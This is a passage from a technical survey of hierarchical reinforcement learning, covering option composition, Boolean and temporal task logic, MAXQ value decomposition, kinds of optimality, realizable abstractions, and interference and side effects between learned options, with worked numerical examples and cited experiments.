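The agent needs a value function to estimate how well each option's policy does on each option's signal. Ten options require 100 value functions, and an eleventh would add 21. The agent can then combine the options to suit many different preferences. If it can seek, avoid or ignore each of ten nutrients, there are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 possible preferences, too many to learn one by one.

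Errors in the values weaken the guarantee, but Barreto and colleagues argue that a high-level policy can often make up for them. If the robot drifts off course, for example, the next choice of direction can correct it. The high-level policy also helps when no single set of weights describes the task, because it can choose new weights each time an option stops.

A weighted sum of signals can't require the agent to satisfy two of them at once, and better values would not remove this limit. If each signal is worth 1 when satisfied, an agent that satisfies only one still earns 1.

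The result also depends on which basic options the agent starts with. In *Constructing an Optimal Behavior Basis for the Option Keyboard*, Alegre, Barreto and colleagues (2025) looked for a set of options that is sufficient for every task whose reward is a weighted sum of the signals. One solution is to learn a set of policies that includes an optimal one for every weighting, but the number of policies often grows exponentially with the number of signals.

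Their method starts with one policy and trains a high-level policy that can choose different weights in different states. It then searches for a weighting whose optimal behaviour the keyboard can't yet produce, learns a new basic policy for that weighting, and repeats until it finds no more. They prove that the final keyboard is optimal for all weightings and never needs more basic policies than the exhaustive solution. In their experiments, the method's advantage over competing methods grew with the number of signals. The agent still needs a lot of training before the first new task arrives, including training the high-level policy for the whole range of weightings.

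A designer may not have to write the signals by hand. Klissarov and colleagues point to a 2026 keyboard by Chandrasekar and Machado, who derive the basic options from the graph Laplacian, a matrix that describes which states are connected. Klissarov and colleagues also note that an agent can recombine its options at every time step. If the task's weights are fixed, such an agent needs no high-level policy, but it no longer commits to any choice for more than one step.

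### Combining goals by logic

Logic can express a strict "and", which a weighted sum cannot. *A Boolean Task Algebra for Reinforcement Learning* (Nangue Tasse, James and Rosman, 2020) covers tasks that end when the agent reaches one of several goals and differ only in which goals are desirable. An agent that has learned the tasks "reach a top room" and "reach a left room" should be able to work out how to reach a room that is both, either, or neither.

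Ordinary value functions don't contain enough information for this, because they describe only the way to the best goal for one task. An agent in the top right room that has learned "reach a top room" may know nothing about getting to the top left. Nangue Tasse and colleagues therefore use an extended value function, Q̄(s,g,a), which gives the value of taking action a in state s and then heading for goal g. The agent incurs a large penalty for ending up at any other goal, so it learns a route to each one. It then combines tasks as follows:

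$$\bar Q_{A \text{ and } B} = \min(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B)$$

$$\bar Q_{A \text{ or } B} = \max(\bar Q_A, \bar Q_B)$$

$$\bar Q_{\text{not } A} = \bar Q_{\text{all}} + \bar Q_{\text{none}} - \bar Q_A$$

In the last formula, "all" is the task in which every goal is desirable, and "none" is the task in which no goal is desirable. The agent takes the action with the highest combined value for any goal.

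Suppose that every move costs 0.1, a desirable goal is worth 2 and an undesirable one −0.1. These are the values of heading for each goal from a square in the top right room:

| Goal | Moves away | "Top" | "Left" | "Top and left" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 12 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Top right | 4 | 1.6 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| Bottom left | 20 | −2.1 | 0.0 | −2.1 |
| Bottom right | 12 | −1.3 | −1.3 | −1.3 |

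The last column shows the smaller of the two values in each row. Its highest entry is for the top left room, so the agent goes there, although it would have gone to the top right for the first task alone.

The calculation is exact because each value is the reward collected along the route plus the reward at the end. The reward along the route is the same in every task, so taking the smaller value is the same as taking the smaller final reward. This requires that actions have predictable results and that all tasks share the same states, actions and possible end points, differing only in their rewards at the goals. For all the laws of Boolean logic to hold, each goal must also have one of two possible rewards. The proof does not cover discounting.

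With two base tasks and four goals, the agent could solve all 16 possible tasks without further learning. In a version with 40 goals, it needed seven base tasks, while an earlier method that could express only "or" needed 40. In a video game, an agent that had learned from images to collect blue objects and to collect squares could immediately collect only blue squares, or anything that was blue or square but not both.

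### Two value functions are enough, if nothing slips

The table also shows that most of this training is unnecessary. From a given square, each goal has only two possible values, one if it is desirable and one if it isn't. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove in *A Goal-Set Characterization of Task Composition in the Boolean Task Algebra* (2026) that an agent therefore needs only the extended value functions for "all" and "none", however many goals there are. For a new task, the agent works out which goals are desirable, then takes their values from "all" and the other goals' values from "none". In their experiments, training more base tasks did not improve final performance.

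This makes the number of solvable tasks less impressive than it sounds. The 16 tasks are the possible subsets of four goals. The agent has learned a route to each goal, and for any subset it takes the route with the best total value.

That no longer works when actions have unpredictable results. Suppose an agent wants to reach A or B and has two actions. The first reaches A 60% of the time and otherwise fails. The second reaches A 45% of the time, B 45% of the time, and fails 10% of the time. If each action is judged by its best chance of reaching a single goal, the first is better, at 60% against 45%. But the second reaches one of the two goals 90% of the time. The separate values for A and B don't show the benefit of keeping both goals within reach.

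Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof prove that, in the worst case, every non-empty set of desirable goals requires a different action. With 16 goals there are 65,535 such sets, so exact composition could require an exponential number of policies.

How much this matters depends on the task. When Nangue Tasse and colleagues made moves slip at random in four rooms, the combined policies remained optimal or nearly optimal. Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof tested both methods with up to 16 goals and slip probabilities of up to 0.5. Both were nearly optimal when slips were rare, but fell further short of optimal as slips became more common. The original method fell shorter than the new one, perhaps because errors build up when the agent combines several approximate value functions. In the video game, however, the new method lost this advantage.

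### Logic over time

Boolean logic can describe where a task should end but not the order of events along the way. Skill Machines, a 2024 method by Nangue Tasse and colleagues, runs Boolean combinations in sequence, so it handles instructions such as "deliver coffee to the office before picking up the mail". Terrés-Caballero and van Hoof also tested their shortcut on this method.

*The Logical Options Framework* (Araki, Li et al., 2021) applies temporal logic directly to options. The agent learns one option for each subgoal, such as reaching delivery address a, b or c. Software translates an instruction written in temporal logic into an automaton, similar to a small flow chart, that tracks which parts of the task are done. The agent then uses its option models to plan over the automaton and the environment together.

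Suppose the instruction is "deliver to a or b, then to c". Address a is 3 steps away and b is 5, but c is 10 steps from a and only 2 from b. An agent that always goes to the nearest permitted address needs 13 steps. Planning over the whole flow chart finds the 7-step route through b.

Only the flow chart changes when the agent gets a new instruction. Across a delivery grid and two simulated robot arms, Araki and colleagues' agent found a good high-level policy in 10 to 50 retraining steps, compared with tens of thousands for the original training. These steps needed no new samples because the agent planned with option models it already had. It therefore retrained the high-level policy but not the options. A new prohibition would require retraining the options too, because each one learned from a reward that includes the penalty for hitting an obstacle.

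The options must be able to start anywhere and must always end at their subgoals, so that they can follow one another in any order. Araki and colleagues ensure this by penalising every step and ending an option's training episodes only at its subgoal. If one square gave the agent a reward on every visit, the best policy might be to stay there and never reach the subgoal. The flow chart must also leave a way to finish the task whatever outside events occur, such as a cancelled delivery.

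Under these conditions, the agent is certain to complete the task. For the result to be as good as the best policy over primitive actions, each subgoal must also be a single state. The agent then always reaches a given subgoal in the same state, so the best route to it is also the best for the rest of the plan.

The robot arms did not meet this last condition, because their subgoals were small regions of space. An arm could have entered a region from many directions and at many speeds, some of which would have made the next movement easier, but its options did not take the next movement into account. A competing method, Reward Machines, learns a separate policy for each stage of a particular task. On the robot arms it needed about ten times as much training but eventually earned higher rewards, probably because it could swing the arm through one subgoal on the way to the next. But its policies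 are specific to the stages of one flow chart, so they may need retraining when the instruction changes.

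## Independence: what it means and what it costs

Araki and colleagues' robot arms could use the same options for many instructions because no option took the next movement into account. This is one kind of independence. There are two others, and an option can have one kind without the rest:

- Context independence: the option acts in the same way whatever called it and whatever will follow. Navigate(B) takes the same route for Get as for Put.
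- Effect independence: running the option doesn't disturb anything that other options need or have already achieved. Navigate(B) moves the taxi but leaves the passenger aboard, so Put can still start.
- Learning independence: training the option doesn't change what other options do. Practising Navigate(Y) leaves Navigate(R) alone if the agent stores them in separate tables, though perhaps not if one neural network produces both.

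Diversity is different from independence. Options are diverse if they behave differently, and some discovery methods reward an agent for finding options that lead to clearly different places. An option that opens a door and one that closes it are diverse, but each undoes what the other does. Conversely, two copies of Navigate(B) in separate tables behave identically, yet the agent can retrain either one without affecting the other.

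### Subgoals that undo each other

The Sussman anomaly, a puzzle from early planning research, shows what can happen without effect independence. Block C sits on block A, and block B is beside them on the table. An agent wants A on B and B on C. It can move one block at a time, and only if nothing is on top of that block. Suppose the agent has one option for each subgoal, and each option uses as few moves as possible.

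The option "B on C" takes a single move but leaves A under two blocks. "A on B" then has to remove both blocks before it can place A, which undoes the first subgoal. The agent has to run both options again and finishes after seven moves. If it starts with "A on B", it needs five. The best plan takes three: C onto the table, B onto C, A onto B.

Neither option takes the other's purpose into account, and the agent could learn them separately, so they have context and learning independence. They lack only effect independence. A version of "B on C" that always put C on the table first would fit into the three-move plan, but it would waste a move whenever the agent wanted only B on C.

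Korf (1985) found a harder case in the 2×2×2 Rubik's Cube. The natural subgoals are to place the pieces one at a time, but every method known at the time had to disturb pieces already in place. Korf therefore searched for macros that each place one more piece and return the earlier ones to their positions by the end. An agent that finishes every macro has all its placed pieces in position whenever it chooses the next macro. The macros' effects are independent only if nothing interrupts them, because the earlier pieces may be out of place partway through a macro.

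In later work he classified subgoals by how they interact. Subgoals are independent if every action changes the distance to only one of them, like two lamps with separate switches. They are serializable if there is an order in which the agent can always achieve them one at a time without undoing an earlier one. Putting on socks and shoes is serializable, because the socks can go on first. The two block subgoals are not serializable. Once B is on C and C is on A, the agent can't get A onto B without moving B off C.

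Whether subgoals are independent also depends on the planner. According to the lecture slides *Subgoal Interactions and Planner Selection*, two subgoals are trivially serializable for a class of partial plans if every plan in the class for one of them can be extended to achieve both. A planner that can insert steps anywhere can extend the plan "put B on C" by adding an earlier step that puts C on the table. An agent that has already run the option to put B on C can only add options after it, so it can't repair a bad start the way a planner could.

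Korf's method applies if a problem is serially decomposable, which means roughly that its state variables can be ordered so that an action's effect on each one depends only on that variable and earlier ones. *Complexity Results for Serial Decomposability* proves that checking for this property is PSPACE-complete. PSPACE-complete problems are at least as hard as NP-complete ones and probably harder, so a designer usually has to rely on knowledge of the particular task to judge in advance whether it has the property.

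### How MAXQ splits up a value

Dietterich's MAXQ method aims for context independence. It does this by keeping what a subtask earns separate from what happens after it ends. If subtask i calls a child a in state s, the value of doing so has two parts:

$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

V(a,s) is the reward the agent can expect while a runs. C(i,s,a), the completion function, is the reward it can expect after a ends and before i finishes. If the child a has children of its own, the agent splits V(a,s) in the same way, down to the primitive actions.

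Take the earlier taxi state in which the passenger waits at R, wants to go to B, and the taxi is one square south of R. The first primitive action is North, with a reward of −1. Completing Navigate(R) after that costs nothing more, because the taxi has arrived. Completing Get still requires a Pickup, for −1. Completing the whole task after Get is worth 12. The parts add up to the value calculated earlier:

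$$-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$$

Get's completion function accounts for the Pickup and the whole task's accounts for the fare, so Navigate(R) stores neither. This lets Get and Put share one Navigate(R).

This sharing doesn't make learning fully independent. Get depends on Navigate, though not the reverse, because Get's completion values reflect where and when Navigate stops. Dietterich's proof that learning converges therefore works from the bottom of the hierarchy upwards. The agent also has to break ties in a fixed order. Two equally good policies for a subtask may tend to end in different places, so switching between them would keep changing the problem for the subtask above.

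### What the taxi can forget

Splitting the value in this way doesn't save memory by itself. If every part of the hierarchy uses the full state, the agent has to store 14,000 numbers, compared with 3,000 for a flat agent that keeps one value for each of six primitive actions in 500 states. The saving comes from state abstraction, which means letting each subtask ignore the parts of the state that don't matter to it:

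| What the agent stores | With the full state | With state abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards of the primitive actions | 3,000 | 8 |
| Completion values for Navigate | 8,000 | 400 |
| Completion values for Get | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values for Put | 1,000 | 104 |
| Completion values for the whole task | 1,000 | 16 |
| Total | 14,000 | 632 |

The values for Navigate depend only on the taxi's square, the target and the next move, which gives 25 × 4 × 4 = 400 combinations. The passenger's location and destination don't matter. At the top level, the agent needs only 16 numbers, one for each state in which Get can end. The top-level saving disappears with discounting, because a longer drive then reduces the value of everything that follows.

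Navigate can safely ignore the passenger, who is part of the state, only if the passenger doesn't affect where the taxi's moves lead, what reward they earn or when Navigate stops. The bumpy street breaks this rule because the penalty for driving there is larger with a passenger aboard.

Dietterich describes a less obvious failure, in which the taxi has a fuel tank and running out of fuel carries a penalty of 20 and ends the episode. The amount of fuel shouldn't affect which way the taxi drives to R, but it does affect the reward for a move, so Navigate's rewards can't be predicted if it ignores fuel. His solution is to have the designer divide the reward. Navigate gets the usual −1 per move, and the top level, which decides when to refuel, gets the penalty. He left the problem of making an agent find this division itself to future research.

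He tested the method on a simulated taxi that sometimes moves in the wrong direction and whose passengers sometimes change their destination. He tuned each agent separately and averaged the results over 100 runs. With state abstraction, which let each subtask ignore irrelevant parts of the state, the hierarchical agent reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps. The flat agent took roughly twice as long to reach that level. Without state abstraction, the hierarchical agent learned more slowly than the flat one.

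In a large maze full of obstacles, by contrast, the hierarchical agent could ignore almost nothing, and it stored 52,043 values, compared with fewer than 16,704 for the flat agent. It still learned about ten times faster. Its subtasks included detailed instructions for following walls and backing out of corners, so the designer's knowledge probably made up for the extra values.

### Recursive, hierarchical and global optimality

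An agent with context-independent subtasks may learn a worse policy than its hierarchy allows. A policy is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy is the best for that subtask alone, given the policies of the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy has a higher expected return, and globally optimal if no policy of any kind does.

Suppose a robot has to leave a room by one of two doors and walk to a goal outside, and it receives a reward of −1 for every step. Door A is 3 steps away and door B is 5. The goal is 9 steps from door A and 4 from door B. The hierarchy has two subtasks, "leave the room" and "go to the goal".

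The quickest way to leave the room is through A, so the recursively optimal policy takes 3 + 9 = 12 steps. The hierarchically optimal policy leaves through B and takes 5 + 4 = 9 steps. If the room also had a hatch 2 steps away and 5 steps from the goal, but the designer had not allowed "leave the room" to use it, the globally optimal policy would still use the hatch and take 2 + 5 = 7 steps.

Leaving the hatch aside, this comparison seems to favour training the exit option for the goal. But suppose the robot later gets a second goal, which is 2 steps from A and 7 from B:

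| Option for leaving the room | Steps to first goal | Steps to second goal | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context-free, uses A | 12 | 5 | 8.5 |
| Trained for the first goal, uses B | 9 | 12 | 10.5 |
| Best door for each goal | 9 | 5 | 7 |

The specialised option takes 3 fewer steps to reach the goal it was trained for and 7 more to reach the other. It is better only if the robot goes to the trained goal more than 70% of the time.

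Dietterich uses a similar maze to argue for recursive optimality. The best way out of the room depends on the goal, so a hierarchically optimal exit option needs to know where the goal is. In general, he says, such an option needs the entire state. If the room has 50 squares and there are 100 possible goals, a policy that depends on the goal has to cover 5,000 combinations of square and goal, while a context-free policy covers only the 50 squares. He concedes that recursively optimal policies may be much worse than hierarchically optimal ones, but considers the gains in learning speed and reuse worth it. A designer can then give subtasks more information where the loss matters.

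This argument's weak point is that recursive optimality puts no limit on the loss. In one of his own examples, the robot can walk back from the second room into the first, and the designer defines the second room's subtask as finished when the robot either reaches the goal or leaves the room. Unless the robot is already near the goal, the quickest way to finish is to go back through a door. It then has to leave the first room again, so it walks back and forth forever without reaching the goal, even though the policy for each subtask is optimal for that subtask.

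### Two ways to choose the right door

One solution is to reward the exit option according to how good each door is. MAXQ allows this with a pseudo-reward, an extra reward that the agent uses only while learning a subtask and that depends on where the subtask ends. With pseudo-rewards of −9 for A and −4 for B, the option correctly chooses B for the first goal.

The designer would have to know these numbers beforehand, which amounts to knowing much of the solution. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts with guesses, solves all the subtasks, uses the results to correct the guesses, and repeats. It eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the subtasks repeatedly may take as long as solving the original problem without a hierarchy.

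If the option isn't given the goal, even perfect pseudo-rewards can only reflect an average over goals. When both goals are equally common, the remaining distance averages (9 + 2)/2 = 5.5 steps from door A and (4 + 7)/2 = 5.5 from door B. The doors get equal pseudo-rewards, so the option takes the nearer one and the robot averages 8.5 steps, the same as before.

The other solution is to replace "leave the room" with two options, "leave by A" and "leave by B". The high-level policy is given the goal and can choose between them, so the robot takes 9 steps to the first goal and 5 to the second. Neither option depends on the goal, so both remain reusable. This works because each option can end in only one place, like the single-state subgoals in Araki and colleagues' method. Dietterich suggests that earlier researchers overlooked the gap between recursive and hierarchical optimality because their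 subtasks had only one end state.

Independence requires a larger library of options. Twenty rooms with two doors each need 40 exit options instead of 20, and the high-level policy has to learn which one to use. But the number of options grows with the number of doors, not the number of goals. With a hundred goals, each room still needs only two options, whereas training a separate exit option for each goal would require a hundred per room.

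Two exit options don't remove every loss. If the robot slides towards B on a slippery floor while heading for A, an agent that runs options to their end will still go to A. If a door is wide, where the robot crosses it may affect the next part of the route, as with the robot arms' subgoals.

### Hierarchically optimal methods

Other researchers have tried to avoid the loss without giving up state abstraction. In ALisp, which Andre and Russell described in work published in 2002, a programmer writes a program for the agent but leaves some of the choices open. The agent learns to make these choices. It divides the value of a choice into three parts:

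$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

The first part is the reward while the chosen action or subroutine runs, and the second is the reward from then until the current subroutine ends. These correspond to V and C in MAXQ. The third part is the reward after the current subroutine ends, which a MAXQ subtask leaves out.

In the two-door room, leaving through A takes 3 steps inside and 9 outside, while leaving through B takes 5 inside and 4 outside. An agent that includes the third part compares −12 with −9 and chooses B. For the second goal, it compares −5 with −12 and chooses A. Andre and Russell showed that learning with this division leads to a hierarchically optimal policy, and that the agent can ignore different parts of the state in each of the three parts of the value. For instance, the distance to a door doesn't depend on the goal. This addresses much of Dietterich's argument, because a subtask can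 take its context into account without using the whole state for every part of its value.

The third part can still be difficult to represent because it covers all later rewards. Marthi, Russell and Andre (2006) proposed calculating it from values the calling subroutine already has. The caller passes down a value for each state in which the subroutine might end, and the subroutine uses these values to make its choices. Only variables that matter to the caller and that the subroutine can change need to be included.

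With 50 squares, two doors and 100 goals, the robot could store 100 distances from squares to doors and 200 values for the doors. That makes 300 numbers, far fewer than 5,000 but more than the 50 entries of the context-free policy. The robot would learn the way to each door once and could use it for every goal. But "leave the room" would no longer be context-independent, because anything that changed the value of the area behind door A could change which door the option used.

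Hierarchical optimality doesn't always require more memory. In the obstacle maze, MAXQ stored more than 52,000 values, while an earlier method by Parr and Russell, which finds hierarchically optimal policies, needed only 4,300 by Parr's account. Their method learns values only where the designer's program leaves a choice open, and there were few such points in this maze.

### When separately solved subtasks are good enough

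A designer might accept some loss if its maximum size were known. Cipollone, Iocchi and Leonetti (2025) prove such a limit in *Realizable Abstractions*. They divide the environment into blocks, such as rooms, and start from a simplified model in which each block is a single state. An action in this model stands for crossing a block. To carry it out, the agent needs an option that starts when the agent enters the block and stops when it leaves.

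The model predicts two things for each action: how much reward the agent will collect inside the block, and how likely and how quickly it will move on to each neighbouring block. The predictions may depend on which block the agent came from, because a room can take longer to cross from one side than from the other. An action is realizable, with tolerances α and β, if there is an option o that satisfies the following conditions from every state s where the agent might enter:

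$$(1-\gamma)\,\big[\tilde V - V^o(s)\big] \le \alpha$$

$$\tilde h(b) - h^o(b \mid s) \le \beta \quad \text{for every neighbouring block } b$$

The symbols with a tilde are the model's predictions. V is the reward collected inside the block, and h is the discounted probability of moving to block b, multiplied by 1 − γ. If an option always reaches b after k steps, h is (1 − γ)γ^k.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that if every action is realizable, the agent can follow any plan made in the model by running the matching options. With rewards between 0 and 1, the result falls short of the model's prediction by at most

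$$\frac{\alpha}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{\beta n}{(1-\gamma)^2(1-\bar\gamma)}$$

where n is the number of blocks and γ̄ is the discount factor of the simplified model. The conditions concern one block at a time. The agent can therefore solve the subtasks separately, and nobody has to optimise the whole policy at once.

This result alone doesn't show that the policy is good, because a model that predicts no reward and no progress would satisfy the conditions trivially. The model must also be admissible, which means that for every possible option it contains an action whose predictions are at least as favourable. If the model is both realizable and admissible, carrying out its best plan gives a policy whose value is within the same limit of the global optimum.

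Suppose both doors in the two-door room lead into the same second room, with the first goal at its far side, and γ is 0.95. The goal is 9 steps from A and 4 from B, so h is about 0.0315 for a robot that enters through A and 0.0407 for one that enters through B. The model makes the same prediction for both robots because they came from the same block. To be admissible, that prediction must be at least 0.0407, which is 0.0092 too high for a robot that came through A. With only three blocks, an error of this size already makes the limit larger than any value the agent could earn. The designer can avoid this by putting the two doorways into different blocks, but the model then needs separate actions for leaving by A and by B, which makes it larger.

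The guarantee is generally useful only for very accurate models. With ten blocks, γ = 0.95, γ̄ = 0.8 and α = 0, the highest possible value is 20. If β is 0.0001, the loss is at most 2, but if β is 0.001, the limit is 20, which is no better than having no guarantee. Yet one extra step on a ten-step crossing is enough to change h by 0.0015. The actual loss may be far smaller than the limit.

Cipollone and colleagues prove that a hierarchy can shorten the horizon, with a γ̄ lower than γ, only if the agent needs some time to leave each block and rewards inside the blocks are rare. In the example, a γ̄ of 0.8 requires every crossing to take at least five steps. If the agent can leave even one block after a single step, γ̄ has to equal γ and the horizon is no shorter.

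RARL is a learning algorithm based on these results. It receives the division into blocks and the simplified model, and trains a separate option for each action and each pair of previous and current blocks. Each option maximises the reward inside its block, subject to a minimum value of h for every neighbouring block. When an option is good enough, the agent stores it permanently. If the option earns less than the model predicted, the agent lowers the prediction and replans.

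The number of training episodes RARL needs grows at most polynomially with the size of the simplified model. The size of the real environment affects this number only through how hard the individual options are to learn. If several blocks have the same structure, the agent can share options between them. In the earlier building with 100 rooms and four floor plans, sharing would reduce one factor in the bound from 100 × 100 to 100 × 4.

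The guarantee depends on assumptions that may be hard to meet. The designer has to supply blocks and transitions that are already accurate enough, since RARL corrects only the rewards. The proof also assumes that old options will still work when a new option elsewhere changes the states in which the agent enters their blocks, even though RARL trained them on the earlier entry states. Cipollone and colleagues call this a "marginal issue", and it would disappear if every option had to succeed from all possible entry states. But unfamiliar entry states seem to be why Meehan and colleagues' five arm options failed in sequence. Cipollone and colleagues' paper has no experiments, so it doesn't show how often the assumption would hold for learned options.

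## Interference between options and ways to limit it

RARL protects a finished option by storing it permanently. Many other agents keep training their options while using them, so a change to one option can harm another. The harm can come through shared parameters, objects in the world, or old experience that no longer matches what the options do.

### Options that share a network

Options that share a neural network usually share most of its weights, the numbers that encode their behaviour. The agent improves an option by moving the weights a small step along a gradient, the direction in which that option's expected reward rises fastest.

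Suppose Grasp and Lift share two weights. Grasp's gradient is (1, 0.5) and Lift's is (−0.8, 0.6). The dot product of the gradients shows whether the options help or harm each other:

$$1 \times (-0.8) + 0.5 \times 0.6 = -0.5$$

The dot product is negative, so a step that improves Grasp makes Lift worse. With a step size of 0.1, Grasp gains about 0.125 and Lift loses about 0.05. If it were positive, practising Grasp would also improve Lift.

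One remedy comes from multi-task learning. Before the agent updates Grasp, it removes the part of Grasp's gradient that conflicts with Lift's. Lift's gradient has length 1, so the conflicting part is −0.5 times that gradient, and removing it leaves

$$(1, 0.5) + 0.5 \times (-0.8, 0.6) = (0.6, 0.8)$$

The dot product of this new direction with Lift's gradient is zero, so Lift loses nothing, at least for small steps. Grasp gains about 0.10 instead of 0.125. But the agent needs an up-to-date gradient for Lift, so it has to keep data for options it isn't running.

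Conflict also does less damage if the agent trains both options at once. The sum of the two original gradients is (0.2, 1.1), and a step in that direction improves both Grasp and Lift. An agent that updates only the running option may take many steps for Grasp before it updates Lift. Joint training still fails if one gradient is much larger. If Grasp's were three times as long, the sum would be (2.2, 2.1), and a step in that direction would hurt Lift as much as before.

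How much options should share depends on how much they have in common. *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing Transfer and Minimizing Interference* (2018) notes that full sharing and no sharing can each be useful, depending on how the data are related, and describes option hierarchies as an explicit way to control how much is shared.

*Online Abstraction with MDP Homomorphisms for Deep Learning* (2018) describes a case in which reusing network weights interfered with learning a new task. An agent that had learned to stack two pucks kept its weights when it began learning to stack three. It repeatedly stacked two pucks, lifted the top one and put it back, and it learned more slowly than an agent that started from scratch. An agent that kept its earlier behaviour as options didn't get stuck in this way.

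### Separate, frozen and distilled options

The simplest protection is to give each option its own network and freeze it after training. Later training then can't damage the option, but can't improve it either. If a designer replaces Lift, a frozen Grasp can't adapt to the grips that the new Lift needs. Memory use also grows with every option, and a new option can't reuse features that an old one has learned.

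*A Deep Hierarchical Approach to Lifelong Learning in Minecraft* (Tessler, Givony and colleagues, 2016) describes two ways of storing options in an agent that plays Minecraft. One is an array of separate networks, and the other is distillation, in which a single new network learns to reproduce the behaviour of several trained ones. The trained networks act as fixed teachers, so the new network can be trained on all the options together. Adding another option later is harder, because training on it may overwrite the old ones unless the agent keeps the old teachers or examples of what they did.

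In parts of Minecraft, Tessler and colleagues' agent performed better than a standard flat agent and needed less experience. This comparison supports reusing options, but it doesn't measure how much worse an option gets when it shares a network.

### Learning everything at once

Bacon and colleagues introduced the option-critic in 2017. With it, an agent learns its option policies, their termination conditions and the high-level policy together, from the task's reward alone, so the designer doesn't have to supply subgoals.

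The original learning rules assume that these three parts have separate parameters. In *On the Role of Weight Sharing During Deep Option Learning*, Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2019) pointed out that this assumption holds for tables but not for the deep networks that researchers had used. In those networks, the parts typically share all layers except the last, so an update to a termination condition also changes the features the option policies rely on.

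Riemer and colleagues derived a new rule that treats all the weights as shared. As a result, the agent multiplies each update to the high-level policy by the probability that the running option stops. Suppose an option stops with probability 0.02 in the middle of a room and 0.9 at a doorway. An update at the doorway then counts 45 times as much, other things being equal, because the high-level policy is much more likely to make a choice there. The rule took about as much computation as the old one. On Atari games, it made learning more stable and faster when options were long.

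This correction makes the update follow the gradient of the agent's total expected reward, so a step that improves one option a lot may still make another slightly worse.

### Training every option from the same experience

Klissarov and Precup (2021), in *Flexible Option Learning*, gave up some separateness on purpose. Normally, when a robot takes a step under option A, only A learns from it. In their method, the agent works out how likely each option was to be in control at that step and trains all of them in proportion. If A brought the agent to state s, the weight of option o is

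$$w(o) = \beta_A(s)\,\mu(o \mid s) + (1-\beta_A(s))\,\mathbb{1}[o = A]$$

Here β_A(s) is the probability that A stops in s, μ(o|s) is the probability that the high-level policy chooses o there, and the last factor is 1 for A and 0 for the others. If A stops with probability 0.2, and the high-level policy chooses A, B and C with probabilities 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the weights are 0.90 for A, 0.06 for B and 0.04 for C.

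Option B can improve while option A is running, so the agent needs less data. This benefit shrinks as options run longer. For example, if A stops with probability 0.02, B's weight drops to 0.006.

When one option learns from actions that another chose, the options may become more alike. Klissarov and Precup limit this with a setting η, the probability that an update trains all the options instead of just the running one. They found that high values of η did not necessarily make the options less varied. Combined with the option-critic, their method improved performance and data efficiency in tasks ranging from small grids to navigation from images.

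B might have acted differently from A, so when the agent estimates B's value, it also weights the reward by the probability that B would have taken the same action, divided by the probability that A would. If B would have taken it with probability 0.1 and A with probability 0.5, the reward counts for a fifth as much. This correction doesn't work for options that always choose the same action in a given state. The supporting theory also assumes that the high-level policy might choose any option in any state, which rules out strict initiation sets.

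### Side effects in the world

Storing options separately does not stop the Reach option from knocking over the cup that the Grasp option must pick up. To prevent this, the agent has to learn options that leave most of the environment unchanged.

Allen and colleagues (2021) applied this idea to planning problems in which actions have predictable results. They searched for macros with focused effects, which have changed only a few state variables by the time they end. One turn of a face on an ordinary Rubik's Cube moves eight of the 20 movable pieces, so it can undo a lot of earlier work. A longer macro may end with only three pieces moved and all the others back in their places.

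Such macros also make it easier to judge progress. Single turns can badly mislead a planner that counts misplaced pieces, since a turn on the way to the solution may displace eight correct pieces, whereas a macro that moves three pieces can displace at most three. Focused macros, unlike Korf's, don't depend on a fixed order of pieces, but they too must run without interruption.

In 2024, Hu and colleagues brought a similar idea to learned options with DUSDi, short for Disentangled Unsupervised Skill Discovery. The designer divides the state into factors, such as a lamp and a door. The agent then learns a policy with one adjustable setting for each factor, and the aim is for each setting to control its own factor and nothing else. If Z_i is the setting for factor S_i, and S_{−i} stands for all the other factors, the agent maximises

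$$\sum_i \big[\, I(Z_i; S_i) - \lambda\, I(Z_i; S_{-i}) \,\big]$$

The symbol I stands for mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reveals about another. Suppose the lamp setting has four equally likely values, and each produces a different brightness. Knowing the brightness then gives 2 bits of information about the setting. If two of the values also leave the door open and the other two leave it shut, knowing the door's position gives 1 bit about the setting. With λ = 0.5, this behaviour scores 2 − 0.5 × 1 = 1.5. The agent could raise its score to 2 by controlling the lamp without affecting the door.

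But the penalty applies only to side effects that vary with the setting. If all four values leave the door open, the setting can't be inferred from the door, so the penalty is zero, even though the agent may have undone what another option achieved. The penalty also only discourages side effects and doesn't prevent them. If the agent can adjust the lamp only by moving the door, it may still score more by doing so than by leaving the lamp alone.

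### Skills built on contact between objects

Some options have to affect several objects. In the game Breakout, for example, a player has to move the paddle to direct the ball. *Granger Causal Interaction Skill Chains* (Chuck, Black and colleagues, 2023) presents COInS, an agent that finds such connections between objects and builds a chain of options from them.

The agent trains two models to predict an object's next state. One uses only that object's state, while the other also uses the state of a second object that may influence it. When a ball flies through empty space, both models predict its path well. When the ball bounces off the paddle, only the model that includes the paddle's state predicts the bounce, so the agent records an interaction. If the ball hits a block, both models fail, and the agent doesn't record an interaction with the paddle.

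COInS first learns to move the paddle to chosen positions. It then uses those positions as its actions while it learns to bounce the ball at chosen angles. Finally, it learns which bounces earn the most reward. The agent trains each skill until its success stops changing, then starts the next. The ball skill takes only the ball and the paddle as input, so it works the same way however the blocks are arranged.

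Chuck and colleagues tested whether this helped in six variants of a custom version of Breakout. The scores below are averages, and higher is better, but each variant has its own scoring system:

| Variant | Flat agent from scratch | Flat agent, pretrained | COInS |
|---|---|---|---|
| One target block, penalty for each bounce | −5.8 | −5.4 | −3.2 |
| The same, with obstacles | −7.1 | −6.1 | −4.2 |
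| Large block to hit in one bounce | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.85 |
| Half the blocks carry a penalty | 2.9 | −7.0 | 3.6 |
| Unbreakable blocks in the centre | −37 | −42 | −12 |
| Reward for landing near a target | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |

The pretrained agent had learned to keep the ball in play but rarely did more than that. In two variants, it did worse than the agent that started from scratch. COInS could aim the ball, which most of the variants require. With the large block, the differences were small compared with the variation between runs.

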